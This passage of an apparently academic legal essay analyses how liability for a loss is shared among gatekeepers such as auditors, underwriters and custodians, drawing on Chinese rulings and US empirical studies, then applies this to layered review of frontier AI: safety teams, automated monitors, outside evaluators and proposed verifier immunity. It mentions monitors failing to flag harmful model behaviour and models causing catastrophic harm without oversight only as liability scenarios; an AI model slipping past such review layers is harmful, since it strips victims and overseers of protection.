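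This theory does not fit investor fraud well. If the auditor could have stopped the sale, its carelessness was a but-for cause of the whole loss. The theory works better when a gatekeeper's mistake concerned only one of several false statements.

Ding (丁), a judge at the Beijing Financial Court, would make each gatekeeper's liability depend on its fault and expertise. A sponsor that acted intentionally would be jointly liable for the whole loss. For negligence within its own field, it would be jointly liable for part of the loss, and other gatekeepers for smaller parts. For negligence outside their fields, they would all owe only a proportionate share. Each gatekeeper would then have the strongest reason to check what it understands best, but less reason to follow up a suspicion about someone else's work.

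How two limits combine is also unclear. Suppose a fraud costs investors $100 million, the company cannot pay, and liability is limited to 25% of the loss for the adviser and 15% for the auditor. If the limits cover separate parts of the loss, investors collect $40 million. If the auditor's 15% lies within the adviser's 25%, they collect only $25 million, and a payment by one gatekeeper reduces what the other owes. The auditor would then have a reason to wait for the adviser to pay, and would expect to pay less for a careless audit. 尤 and 赵 note that lawyers have not agreed on how the gatekeepers should divide the payments among themselves.

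### Chinese rules and rulings since 2022

In January 2022, China's Supreme People's Court narrowed gatekeepers' joint liability under the Securities Law to intentional wrongdoing and gross negligence. In *Liability for securities intermediaries under new interpretations*, Liu and Deng expected percentage limits on this liability to become less common as a result. The limits, mostly below 30%, had no clear basis in the statute, and it seemed illogical to them to find a firm grossly negligent and then make it pay only a small part of the loss. They thought gatekeepers who were merely careless might still owe damages under general tort law, in proportion to their fault.

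Chinese courts have kept these limits. In June 2024 the Supreme People's Court published a ruling with limits of 25% and 15% as a model for other judges, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC Releases Typical Cases of Financial Fraud* (2024). The court did not name the parties, but the facts match Zhong'anke. Lexology's *Securities Litigation* (2026), in a chapter by other Han Kun lawyers, reports that courts still set different percentages according to each gatekeeper's duties, fault and contribution to the loss. An auditor can escape liability if it prudently checked another institution's work before relying on it.

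In May 2025, the Supreme People's Court and the China Securities Regulatory Commission issued *关于严格公正执法司法服务保障资本市场高质量发展的指导意见* (2025), which contains no formula for the percentages. Under the guidance, courts should judge gatekeepers mainly by their professional standards and should also pursue suppliers and others who help a company falsify its accounts. 邓, 刘 and 王 (2026) report in *2025 证券公司法律风险年终总结与展望* that courts ordered such helpers to pay damages in two cases in 2025. Each additional defendant who can pay makes it less likely that investors or gatekeepers will have to absorb the company's share.

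That year, courts also extended partial joint liability to custodians, which hold an investment product's money and monitor its use. In separate cases, the financial courts in Beijing and Shanghai held custodians jointly liable to some extent for failing to check where the money went. Underwriters and other gatekeepers have begun suing one another over what they paid. 邓 and colleagues find these rulings too mechanical because they do not settle which gatekeeper had the main duty to check and which could rely on that gatekeeper's work.

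Chinese courts will probably face these questions again soon. They accepted 27,000 securities cases in 2025, nearly 64% more than in 2024, according to Caixin's *China Securities Cases Rise in 2025 as Courts Step Up Market* (2026).

Regulators can also penalize an auditor directly, though such a penalty does not compensate investors. Caixin's *China Hits Domestic Auditor With Record Penalty Over Fraud Case* (2026) describes a 243 million yuan penalty on the audit firm Zhongxingcai Guanghua, made up of 32.6 million yuan in confiscated revenue and a 210 million yuan fine.

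### Three ways to limit an auditor to 20%

Suppose an auditor is the only gatekeeper in a $100 million fraud, and a court finds the manager 80% at fault and the auditor 20%. If the manager is bankrupt, the auditor pays $20 million under proportionate liability, under joint liability limited to 20% of the loss, and under joint liability capped at $20 million. Investors lose the other $80 million in each case.

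The rules produce different results when the manager can pay. Under proportionate liability, the auditor still bears $20 million. With a 20% limit on joint liability, investors can collect $20 million from the auditor, which might then recover some of it from the manager. If the two divided that $20 million by fault, the auditor would end up bearing only $4 million. With the money cap and ordinary contribution, it would bear its full $20 million share.

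The effect of a money cap also depends on the size of the loss. In the next table, the manager is bankrupt, and a careful audit reduces the chance of an undetected fraud, and of the auditor having to pay for it, by ten percentage points. The audit costs 5% of the possible loss, so it is always worth doing. The last three columns show how much the audit reduces the auditor's expected damages, in millions of dollars.

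| Possible loss | Cost of a careful audit | Full joint liability | 20% share or 20% limit | $20 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 500 | 25 | 50 | 10 | 2 |

If an auditor can pay in full, it checks carefully in every case under full joint liability. With a 20% share or a 20% limit, it never checks carefully. With the cap, it checks the small company carefully but not the two larger ones.

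### Principle and the supply of auditors

Kit Barker and Jenny Steele argue in *Drifting towards Proportionate Liability* (2015) that the move to proportionate liability lacks a sound principle. Australia's experience makes their objection hard to dismiss. Insurance problems are a reason to reduce what professionals pay, but they do not justify making investors, rather than a careless but solvent auditor, bear a bankrupt manager's share.

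The main reply is that if full joint liability bankrupts auditors or drives them away from risky clients, later investors will have fewer gatekeepers to protect them. 刘 and 邓 warn that liability for a single bond could destroy a gatekeeper. Reuters Breakingviews' commentary on the first Wuyang judgment, *China takes clumsy swipe at sloppy credit ratings*, warned that many companies might struggle to refinance their debts in the bond market.

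Caixin's *Kangmei Verdict Spurs Wave of Independent Directors to Quit* (2021) reports that outside directors left about a dozen listed companies after the judgment, which is some evidence that liability can drive people away. But China has thousands of listed companies, and a part-time director can give up a seat more easily than an audit firm can give up auditing. The directors also feared a rule that already had percentage limits. Even the lowest limit in Kangmei, 5%, came to about 123 million yuan, which would ruin most individuals.

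The supply argument therefore supports a money cap better than it supports proportionate liability. A large audit firm can pay for a $20 million loss without risking its survival, so it doesn't need its bill reduced to $4 million. After a $5 billion fraud, a 20% share would still be $1 billion. A cap near the amount the firm can insure would protect the firm after the large fraud and let investors recover the full $20 million after the smaller loss. The cap's weakness, listed in the last row of the table, is that auditors of the largest companies would have little reason to check more carefully unless they faced fines, bans or the loss of clients.

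## Measured effects of changing the liability rule

The economic models make conflicting predictions about whether proportionate liability makes auditors more or less careful, so researchers have studied what happened after lawmakers and courts changed the rules. US auditors became more lenient after the 1995 Act. But outside auditing, several studies find that some kinds of harm became rarer after states limited joint and several liability.

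### Auditors after 1995

An auditor with substantial doubt about whether a client can stay in business for another year must add a "going-concern" warning to its report. The client will dislike the warning, but it protects the auditor because investors who lose money when the company fails will find it harder to argue that the audit report misled them. An auditor with less to fear from lawsuits might therefore give fewer warnings.

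Geiger and Raghunandan (2001), in *Bankruptcies, audit reports, and the Reform Act*, examined the audit reports of 383 companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1991 and 1998. They controlled for each company's size and financial condition, whether it had defaulted on its debts, and delays in the audit report and the bankruptcy filing. After the 1995 Reform Act, auditors were less likely to have warned investors before a bankruptcy. Geiger (2001), in *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation*, a summary for accountants, adds that auditors gave fewer warnings about companies with mild financial problems. This is consistent with lower legal risk being the cause, because auditors have more room for judgement about such companies.

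A later study, Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama's *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments* (2006), covers 694 financially stressed companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 2001. Warnings again became significantly less common after the Act, and the drop was sharpest among the six largest accounting firms, which had the most money to lose under joint and several liability.

Lee and Mande (2003), in *The Effect of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995*, measured discretionary accruals at 2,600 companies in the three years before and after the Act. A company's profit depends partly on accruals, such as sales it has made but not yet been paid for. Discretionary accruals rest on managers' estimates, so managers can raise the reported profit by estimating optimistically. After the Act, accruals that increased profits rose among clients of the six largest audit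 firms but not among clients of smaller firms.

All three studies suggest that large audit firms became more willing to accept what their clients wanted, but they are weaker evidence that audits became worse overall. *There's No Place Like Home* notes that going-concern warnings precede only about half of all bankruptcies, and that other factors, such as press coverage of the client, also influence whether auditors issue them.

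Studying only bankrupt companies also leaves out false alarms. Suppose 1,000 companies are in financial trouble and 100 will fail. If auditors warn about 200 companies, including 50 of those that fail, they miss 50 failures and raise 150 false alarms. If they become less cautious and warn about 120, including 40 that fail, they miss 60 failures but raise only 80 false alarms. A study of the bankrupt companies would count the 10 extra failures that auditors missed but not the 70 false alarms they avoided.

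Warnings also don't measure how hard an auditor worked. An auditor might do the same tests as before but be less willing to issue a warning about a doubtful client. Patterson and Wright's model treats this decision as separate from effort, and the drop in warnings is better evidence about the decision than about effort.

### Why the 1995 studies cannot isolate proportionate liability

Lee and Mande describe the end of joint and several liability as the Act's most significant reform. But other legal changes reduced auditors' risk at about the same time. *Auditor Settlements of Securities Class Actions* (2017) explains that after the Supreme Court's 1994 ruling on people who only aid a fraud, investors had to show that the auditor was a primary violator. This is difficult because an auditor is rarely the main architect of a fraud.

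The 1995 Act made it harder for investors to start a case. Donelson and Prentice, who study fraud claims against auditors, explain that investors must meet special requirements when they describe the defendant's state of mind in their complaint. They also cannot demand the defendant's documents while the judge considers a motion to dismiss. Evidence that an auditor acted recklessly is often in the auditor's own files, so investors may lose the case before they can see it.

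This makes the studies hard to interpret. For example, suppose an auditor is the only gatekeeper in a $100 million fraud, the manager is bankrupt, and the auditor is 20% at fault. The auditor would owe the full $100 million under joint and several liability but $30 million under the 1995 Act. The figures in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Legal change | Chance that the auditor has to pay | Amount it would owe | Expected payment |
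|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Lawsuits become harder to win | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| The auditor's liability is limited | 20% | 30 | 6 |
| Both | 10% | 30 | 3 |

Either change alone would cut the auditor's expected payment by at least half, so a researcher who sees auditors becoming more lenient cannot tell which change caused it. *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002) reports that in 2000 the SEC said auditors' legal environment had changed significantly since 1994. That period includes both the Supreme Court's ruling and the Act.

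The sharper change at the largest firms could reflect either proportionate liability or a rule that makes lawsuits harder to bring, since both should matter most to the firms with the most money to lose from being sued. Their clients were also larger and may have had other reasons to report higher profits in the late 1990s.

Boone, Khurana and Raman (2011), in *Litigation Risk and Abnormal Accruals*, note that the Act applied to all lawsuits filed from 1 January 1996, whatever the year of the alleged wrongdoing. An auditor that expected the bill to pass could therefore have relaxed its standards before the bill became law. If some did, comparing audits before and after the Act would understate its effect.

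Boone and colleagues also point out that the Act affected all companies at once, as Lee and Mande acknowledged. Boone and colleagues compare clients with different levels of legal risk, using 67 lawsuits against the largest audit firms between 1989 and 2007 and a control group of clients whose auditors were not sued. Lawsuits and accruals affect each other, because the risk of a lawsuit may make an auditor stricter and inflated profits make a lawsuit more likely. A simple comparison could mix up the two effects, so they estimated both together.

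Boone and colleagues found evidence of both, and also that the risk of a lawsuit fell after the Act. Once they accounted for the lower risk, the Act had no separate overall effect on accruals. They cite Francis and Krishnan (2002), who likewise suggest that auditors are more likely to issue a going-concern warning when they are more likely to be sued.

The results of Boone and colleagues do not rule out an effect of proportionate liability, which could itself have reduced the number of lawsuits, as the accounting firms had predicted. The results also fit the explanation that only the stricter requirements for lawsuits mattered.

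Later Supreme Court rulings provide a cleaner test of access to the courts, because they changed which lawsuits could succeed without changing how defendants share damages. *The Changing Landscape of Auditor Litigation and Its Implication for Audit Quality* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) describes a study of two of these rulings, *Tellabs* and *Janus*. Federal appeals courts in different regions had applied different standards, so the same ruling affected some regions more than others. The study measured audit quality by how often companies had to correct their accounts and how strongly share prices reacted to unexpected profits. A weaker reaction suggests investors trust the figures less.

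After both rulings, audit quality fell in the regions where suing auditors became harder. After *Tellabs*, it also rose in the regions where suing them became easier. This is better evidence than the 1995 studies because audit quality moved in opposite directions in different regions at the same time, which a national economic boom or scandal would not easily explain.

A third ruling, *StoneRidge* (2008), limited investors' ability to sue accountants and investment banks that play a secondary role in a fraud. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Has Decreased Litigation Risk Changed U.S. Audit Firm Behavior?*, investors perceived a drop in auditors' legal risk after the ruling, but auditors' reputation did not change correspondingly. The two usually change together because a big lawsuit affects both.

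These rulings suggest that the changes after 1995 could have occurred because lawsuits became harder to pursue, even if proportionate liability had no effect. Comparing claims under different statutes would not fully separate the two effects. Section 11 claims kept joint and several liability, but they also avoided the new requirements for describing an auditor's state of mind, because they do not require proof of it.

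### Differences between US states

States differ both in who may sue an auditor for negligence and in how defendants share the damages. Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016), in *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting*, used both differences to compare states. They found that auditors were more likely to issue going-concern warnings to financially distressed clients in states where auditors faced greater liability.

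States with stricter liability may differ in other ways, so the study also looked at two sudden changes in the law. California in 1992 and New Jersey in 1995 sharply narrowed auditors' liability to third parties, such as lenders who relied on the accounts. Auditors then became less likely to warn about distressed companies in those states, compared with similar companies elsewhere.

Both changes concerned who could sue. Auditors in New Jersey stopped owing anything to many lenders, a much bigger change than owing them 20% of their loss instead of all of it. The study's best causal evidence therefore supports the general prediction that auditors respond to legal risk. The evidence on joint liability comes only from the broader comparison, where its effect is mixed with that of the rules on who may sue.

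Other studies of state law have the same limitation. *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting* (Gaver, Paterson and Pacini, 2012) examined 3,107 observations of the reserves that insurance companies set aside for future claims between 1993 and 2004. An insurer can report a higher profit by setting aside too little. The sample included only private insurers operating in a single state, which helped to exclude the effects of federal securities law. The results indicate that state liability standards affect auditors' behaviour, but those standards determine which outsiders can sue for negligence.

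*What happens when auditors are sued?*, from the Fox School of Business, reports similar findings by Barbara Su and colleagues. They found that auditors did better work in states where they faced a higher risk of being sued, and that their clients found it easier to borrow. This benefit would not show up in studies of lawsuits and audit fees alone.

A study of the "audit interference rule" by Hyun Jong Park and colleagues comes closer to the question of sharing a loss. Under this rule, an auditor can blame a client's own negligence only if that negligence interfered with the audit. According to Fox School of Business' *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality*, some states rejected the rule between 2000 and 2015, which moved legal risk from auditors to clients. The affected clients paid higher audit fees and were less likely to have to correct their accounts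 later.

The earlier theory predicts this result when the client can pay, because a client that bears more of the loss has more reason to buy a better audit. The result is some evidence that reducing an auditor's share need not make audits worse. It is much weaker evidence for bankrupt clients, which cannot pay their share and may have no interest in a careful audit. Fewer corrections could also mean that auditors found fewer old mistakes, although the higher fees make better audits a more likely explanation.

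### Births and accidental deaths

Researchers have studied joint and several liability more directly in medicine. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod 2006) uses birth certificates from 1989 to 2001 to study four kinds of change in US liability law. Its sample is about 2.4 million births, 10% of those in states that changed at least one of the laws. Seven states changed their rules on joint and several liability in that period. Illinois and Ohio limited joint and several liability, then had to restore it when courts struck down the new laws.

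Currie and MacLeod counted a state as having limited joint and several liability if only a defendant at least 50% responsible could owe the whole loss. They compared births in the same county before and after a change, allowing for each state's existing trend and for the mother's age, education and other characteristics. The table shows the results in percentage points, next to the effect of capping damages for pain and suffering.

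| Outcome | Average rate | Limiting joint and several liability | Capping damages for pain and suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 21.7% | −1.7 | +1.2 |
| Preventable complications | 26.5% | −3.5 | +1.6 |
| Low Apgar score | 3.1% | No clear change | No clear change |

Preventable complications, such as excessive bleeding, fell by about 13% of the average rate. Complications that a doctor could hardly prevent, such as a baby in the breech position, did not change. This makes it less likely that mothers were simply healthier after the reforms. But babies' Apgar scores, which measure a newborn's condition, did not improve.

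The result for complications is more reliable than the one for Caesareans. When Currie and MacLeod studied each kind of law separately, the effect on Caesareans shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant, while complications still fell by 2.4 points. The Caesarean result also depended on allowing trends to differ between states. Both results held when they left out each large state in turn, but seven states is still a small number.

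One test uses laws that courts struck down. A new liability law usually applies only to future mistakes, but when a court strikes one down, the old rule can apply to mistakes that doctors made while the law was in force. Doctors who expect this would probably change their behaviour before the ruling. In the year before courts struck down limits on joint and several liability, preventable complications rose by about 2.5 points. Few obstetricians are likely to have followed the constitutional lawsuits, but hospitals' lawyers may have.

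Other medical studies give some support. The research review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a study by Iizuka of hospital records from 1994 to 2007, which also found fewer preventable complications after states limited joint and several liability. Currie and MacLeod report an earlier study of elderly heart patients by Kessler and McClellan, which found that deaths within a year fell by 0.4% and hospital spending rose by 3.4% after a group of reforms that included limits on joint and several liability.

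Yang, Studdert and Subramanian (2012), in *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?*, found no association between adverse birth outcomes and either tort reforms or the price of doctors' liability insurance. They suspect that fear of lawsuits leads obstetricians to take more precautions than are worthwhile. These results only partly conflict with those of Currie and MacLeod, who also found no effect on Apgar scores. The improvements Currie and MacLeod did find were in how doctors managed labour, and these may not have been large enough to affect newborns' health.

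The evidence goes beyond medicine. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental death and the rule of joint and several liability*, found that death rates from many types of accident fell after states replaced joint and several liability with rules that hold defendants liable only for the harm they cause. If joint and several liability were needed to make wealthy defendants careful, one would expect death rates to have risen.

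### Whether the same mechanisms apply to gatekeepers

Currie and MacLeod explain the births result by arguing that joint and several liability weakens the connection between what a doctor does and what the doctor pays. If a doctor and a nurse both make mistakes, the hospital may pay for the doctor's mistake, and the doctor may pay for the nurse's. They represent a doctor's expected liability as:

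*L* = *λDa* + (1 − *λ*)*Hb*

Here *a* is the chance that the doctor makes an error, *b* is the chance that the hospital's staff make one, and *D* and *H* are the expected liabilities from each. If *λ* is 1, the doctor pays only for their own errors. A lower *λ* means more of the doctor's liability comes from other people's errors.

For example, suppose care reduces the chance of an error by the doctor from 10% to 5%, and each error leads to liability of 100. If *λ* is 1, care saves the doctor 5. If *λ* is 0.6, it saves only 3, because care doesn't change the doctor's liability for the hospital's errors.

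Insurance covers most of what doctors owe in damages, and insurers usually do not raise a doctor's premiums after a claim. Currie and MacLeod therefore think doctors care mainly about whether they are sued, because a lawsuit takes time and damages their reputations. After the reform, patients have to pursue whoever was most responsible, so a lawsuit against a doctor becomes a better sign that the doctor was at fault. Hospitals also gain a reason to improve their procedures, so that courts do not find them more than 50% responsible.

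The weak point in Currie and MacLeod's argument is the assumption that the reform raises *λ*. Their model shows that care improves if it does, but does not prove the assumption. They acknowledge that earlier work by Kornhauser and Revesz and others found that incentives could become stronger or weaker.

This assumption is doubtful for an auditor whose client's manager is bankrupt. In the formula, the doctor pays for the hospital's errors whether or not the doctor is careful. But an auditor owes the manager's share only if the auditor was careless and the fraud went undetected. Joint and several liability therefore makes carelessness more expensive for the auditor, and limiting that liability makes it less expensive.

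The mechanism applies better when gatekeepers guard against different errors. If an auditor may have to pay for an underwriter's failure to check a patent, checking the revenue figures more carefully will not remove that risk. The mechanism also applies to a small audit firm that expects a richer co-defendant to pay for its mistakes. Proportionate liability might make such a firm more careful, provided it has enough money or insurance to pay its own share.

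Carvell and colleagues offer a different explanation for the fall in accidental deaths. Under joint and several liability, both the victim and a wealthy defendant may ignore a party with too little money to be worth suing. Under proportionate liability, the wealthy defendant can reduce what it owes by proving that the poorer party was at fault, so it has a reason to bring that party into court. Poorer parties who expect this may take more care.

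Suppose the manager in the $100 million fraud has only $1 million left and it would cost the auditor $2 million to prove the manager's fault. Under joint and several liability, the auditor could recover at most $1 million in contribution, so it would not try. Under proportionate liability, proving that the manager was 70% at fault would cut what the gatekeepers owe by up to $70 million. The manager would then face a lawsuit and could lose the remaining $1 million. This qualifies David Debenham's argument that joint and several liability encourages auditors to bring other wrongdoers into the case, because the rule does so only if those people have enough money to be worth pursuing.

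Guttel and Leshem argue that the division of damages does not affect care under negligence. They explain that Carvell and colleagues reach a different result because courts in the Carvell model wait until after the accident to decide how much care was right. In that model, taking more care gradually reduces a party's liability, but no known standard guarantees that the party will avoid liability. This fits auditing fairly well, since auditors cannot be sure how a court will judge their work.

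The rest of the mechanism is less suited to a large corporate fraud. The company's managers are usually the first people investors sue, and they may face prosecution, so the threat of another claim from the auditor would add little. It might have more effect on minor participants, such as a supplier that confirmed false sales, but it would make the supplier more honest without giving the auditor a reason to check more. Accident statistics cannot separate these effects because they record only whether someone died, not which party became more careful.

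Medicine also offers some evidence on whether liability drives professionals away. Currie and MacLeod describe a paper by Klick and Stratmann, who argue that caps on damages increased the supply of doctors but that abolishing joint and several liability reduced it. Their estimates ranged from small to very large depending on the statistical method, so they deserve little weight. Still, the results fit the argument that caps keep professionals in the market better than proportionate liability does.

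### Partners who no longer pay for each other

The argument that joint liability encourages gatekeepers to watch each other applies mainly where one party is well placed to monitor and control the others (*The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety*). Audit firms that become limited liability partnerships offer a possible test. In a traditional partnership, partners can lose their homes and savings because of a colleague's bad audit. A limited liability partnership protects their personal assets from such claims. If liability for colleagues' audits makes partners check each other's work, they should check less after the switch.

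Suppose a firm has $20 million and ten equal partners, each with another $2 million of personal assets. A claim for $40 million would take everything. Reviewing a colleague's audit would take $30,000 worth of a partner's time and reduce the chance of such a claim by one percentage point. In a traditional partnership, the review saves the reviewer an expected $40,000, half from their share of the firm and half from their personal assets. With limited liability, it saves only $20,000, so the review is no longer worthwhile.

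Lennox and Li (2012) study limits on partners' personal liability in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, and Firth, Mo and Wong (2012) study how audit firms' legal form relates to the caution of their reports in China. These limits change joint liability within a firm, so their effects are only a rough guide to joint liability between an auditor and an underwriter. Partners share profits and a name, so they still have reasons to monitor each other after their personal liability ends. They can also look at each other's files, while an underwriter may not see the auditor's. Limited liability also reduces the total amount the firm and its partners can lose, so worse audits after the change would not necessarily mean that partners had stopped monitoring each other.

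None of this research directly measures how two separate gatekeepers respond when the rule for sharing a loss between them changes. The studies of auditors mostly follow one gatekeeper and its client, and the medical studies measure the combined result of everyone's care. They cannot show whether a second gatekeeper checks more or leaves the work to the first.

A researcher might be able to use Illinois to measure how the liability rule affects the hours gatekeepers work. The state limited joint and several liability from March 1995 until December 1997. If the limit covered financial losses, the researcher could look for private companies whose property values both an auditor and an outside valuer had checked for the same lender. The hours each of them worked before, during and after the limit could then be compared with hours in a state that kept the same rule throughout. Illinois also capped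 damages for pain and suffering during this period, but a lender suing over a bad loan would not claim those damages.

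## Dividing blame among layers of AI review

A frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models, may pass through several layers of review. The developer's engineers test it, and an internal safety team looks for dangerous abilities. Automated monitors, often AI models themselves, track what it does. An outside evaluator may also test it. The business that deploys the system decides who can use it and what it can control. If the same flaw gets past every layer and people are hurt, a court must decide how to divide the blame among the reviewers, as it would after a fraud that several gatekeepers missed.

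Unlike the bankrupt manager in the $100 million fraud, a frontier developer usually has far more money than anyone who evaluates its models, so victims can normally collect from the party most at fault. The uncollectible share becomes a problem only when the loss exceeds what the developer can pay.

The five layers also involve fewer than five defendants. An employer is liable for its employees' negligence, so the engineers and the internal safety team count as one party.

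| Layer | Typical fault | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Development team | Builds a model with a dangerous flaw | Developer |
| Internal safety team | Misses the flaw or approves release anyway | Developer |
| Automated monitor | Fails to flag harmful behaviour | Whoever runs it |
| Outside evaluator | Misses the flaw in testing | Evaluator, if it owed the victims a duty |
| Deployer | Gives the system too much access or ignores warnings | Deployer |

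### European product liability

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, known as the Product Liability Directive, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

Liability under the directive is strict. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. They can sue the manufacturer of the product and the manufacturer of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative can be liable too. A business also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service,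 but a deployer that only uses an AI system as supplied does not.

When two or more of these businesses are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable. Suppose a household robot injures someone because of a flaw in the AI model that controls it, and the damages are €1 million. The victim can collect the full amount from either the robot's maker or the model's developer. Whichever pays can then seek contribution from the other under national law. The one exception is that a very small software company can have its customer waive this right in advance. A robot maker that had agreed to this would bear the whole €1 million if the victim sued it first.

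Outside evaluators are not on the directive's list of liable businesses. An evaluator that tests a model and writes a report supplies no part of the product. It might be covered if it also sold monitoring software that the developer built into the system, because that software would be a component. A developer also cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party, such as a careless evaluator, contributed to the damage.

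The directive protects only individuals, and only against losses such as injury, damage to personal property and loss of personal data. If an AI system attacked a company's computers, the company would have to rely on national law, as would anyone who wanted to sue an evaluator.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar claim against a product certifier in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). A French company made breast implants from industrial silicone and then became insolvent. A German patient sued the body that had certified the company's quality system. The court held that national law decides whether patients can recover from a certifier. It also held that the certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, but had to do everything necessary once it had evidence that they might not meet the requirements. This standard is close to the red-flag rule for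 US underwriters and has the same weakness.

### Who can be sued in the United States

No federal statute sets out who pays when an AI system causes harm, so victims rely mainly on state negligence and product liability law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue such claims over her son's death against both the company behind a chatbot and Google, which she accused of supplying a component. The ruling decided only that the claims could go ahead, but it shows that a plaintiff can try to hold more than one company in the supply chain liable. If she succeeded, state law would determine how the companies split the loss.

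California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general enforces it through fines, which do not compensate victims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere.

An evaluator's duty to outsiders is less certain than a developer's. Many US courts follow a rule in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* for people who carelessly perform a safety service for someone else. They can be liable for physical harm to outsiders if their carelessness increased the danger, if they had taken over a duty their client owed to the outsiders, or if the harm came from reliance on their work. An evaluator whose favourable report persuaded a developer to release a model might meet the last condition.

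That rule does not cover purely financial losses. For those, a court might borrow from the law on auditors, which in some states lets very few outsiders sue for negligence. This is an inference, as courts have had little occasion to rule on AI evaluators.

### Immunity for licensed evaluators

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before the House, would largely settle the question in evaluators' favour. It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", here called a verifier. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 with six sponsors from both parties and referred to two committees. OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill may move slowly, since Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared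 Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the AI bills approved by committees had reached the House floor.

The bill would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own published safety framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an outside verifier to judge whether the framework and other precautions were good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months.

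The bill would make licensed verifiers immune from all claims for losses that result from a "catastrophic risk" of a model they had assessed. It defines this as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the bill lists, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

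The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had followed the bill's requirements and the government's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Victims also could not demand its documents until the court had considered a motion to dismiss, a restriction that investors suing auditors have faced since 1995. There is no exception for property damage, so a verifier that deliberately ignored a flaw would owe nothing to the owners of a power station destroyed as a result.

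Neither the annual auditors nor the developers would get such immunity, although the auditors would have a narrower job. The bill also preserves generally applicable state laws, which should include ordinary negligence and product liability law, so a verified developer would have no safe harbour. By contrast, California's Senate Bill 813, proposed in 2025, would have given developers some protection against injury lawsuits if a licensed private body had certified their models.

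The FRONTIER Act would penalize verifiers by revoking their licences rather than by making them pay damages. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure happened because the developer did not carry out that remedy. A verifier could hire specialists for part of the work but, unlike a US lead auditor that openly divides an audit, would remain fully responsible for that part.

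The verifier is also a weaker gatekeeper than an auditor, because the bill does not require its approval before a model is released. It can report a flaw, and must refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then restrict the model. Even if victims could sue verifiers, they would still have to show that the developer or the Secretary would have acted on a warning. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly argues in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves, and calls for mandatory repairs and a "clear allocation of responsibilities".

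### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI agreed to hire outside auditors without waiting for Congress, signing a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a self-regulatory plan based on internal controls and independent audits.

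Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed that each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

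None of these five commitments concerns liability, so what an auditor owes will depend on ordinary law and on its contract with the developer. Audit contracts often limit what the client can claim, and a developer might also promise to cover any damages the auditor has to pay to others. Such a promise would not hurt victims as long as the developer was solvent, but it would remove the auditor's financial reason to be careful. Because there is no completion date, a developer could also release a model before the auditor has reviewed it, and the auditor could then say that its work could not have prevented the harm.

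Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the agreement as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The question is still fair, because a court can hold an auditor negligent only by comparing its work with a standard of proper work. Financial auditors have detailed standards, but AI evaluators have few settled ones. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

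### Computing each reviewer's share

Suppose a court does hold two reviewers liable, the developer's safety team (A) and an outside evaluator (B). They look for the same error, which will cause a loss of 100 if both miss it. A misses it 10% of the time if careful and 50% if careless. B misses it 20% of the time if careful and 40% if careless. Their misses are independent.

| Who is careless | Chance that both miss | Expected harm | Harm added by carelessness |
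|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% × 20% = 2% | 2 | 0 |
| Only A | 50% × 20% = 10% | 10 | 8 |
| Only B | 10% × 40% = 4% | 4 | 2 |
| Both | 50% × 40% = 20% | 20 | 18 |

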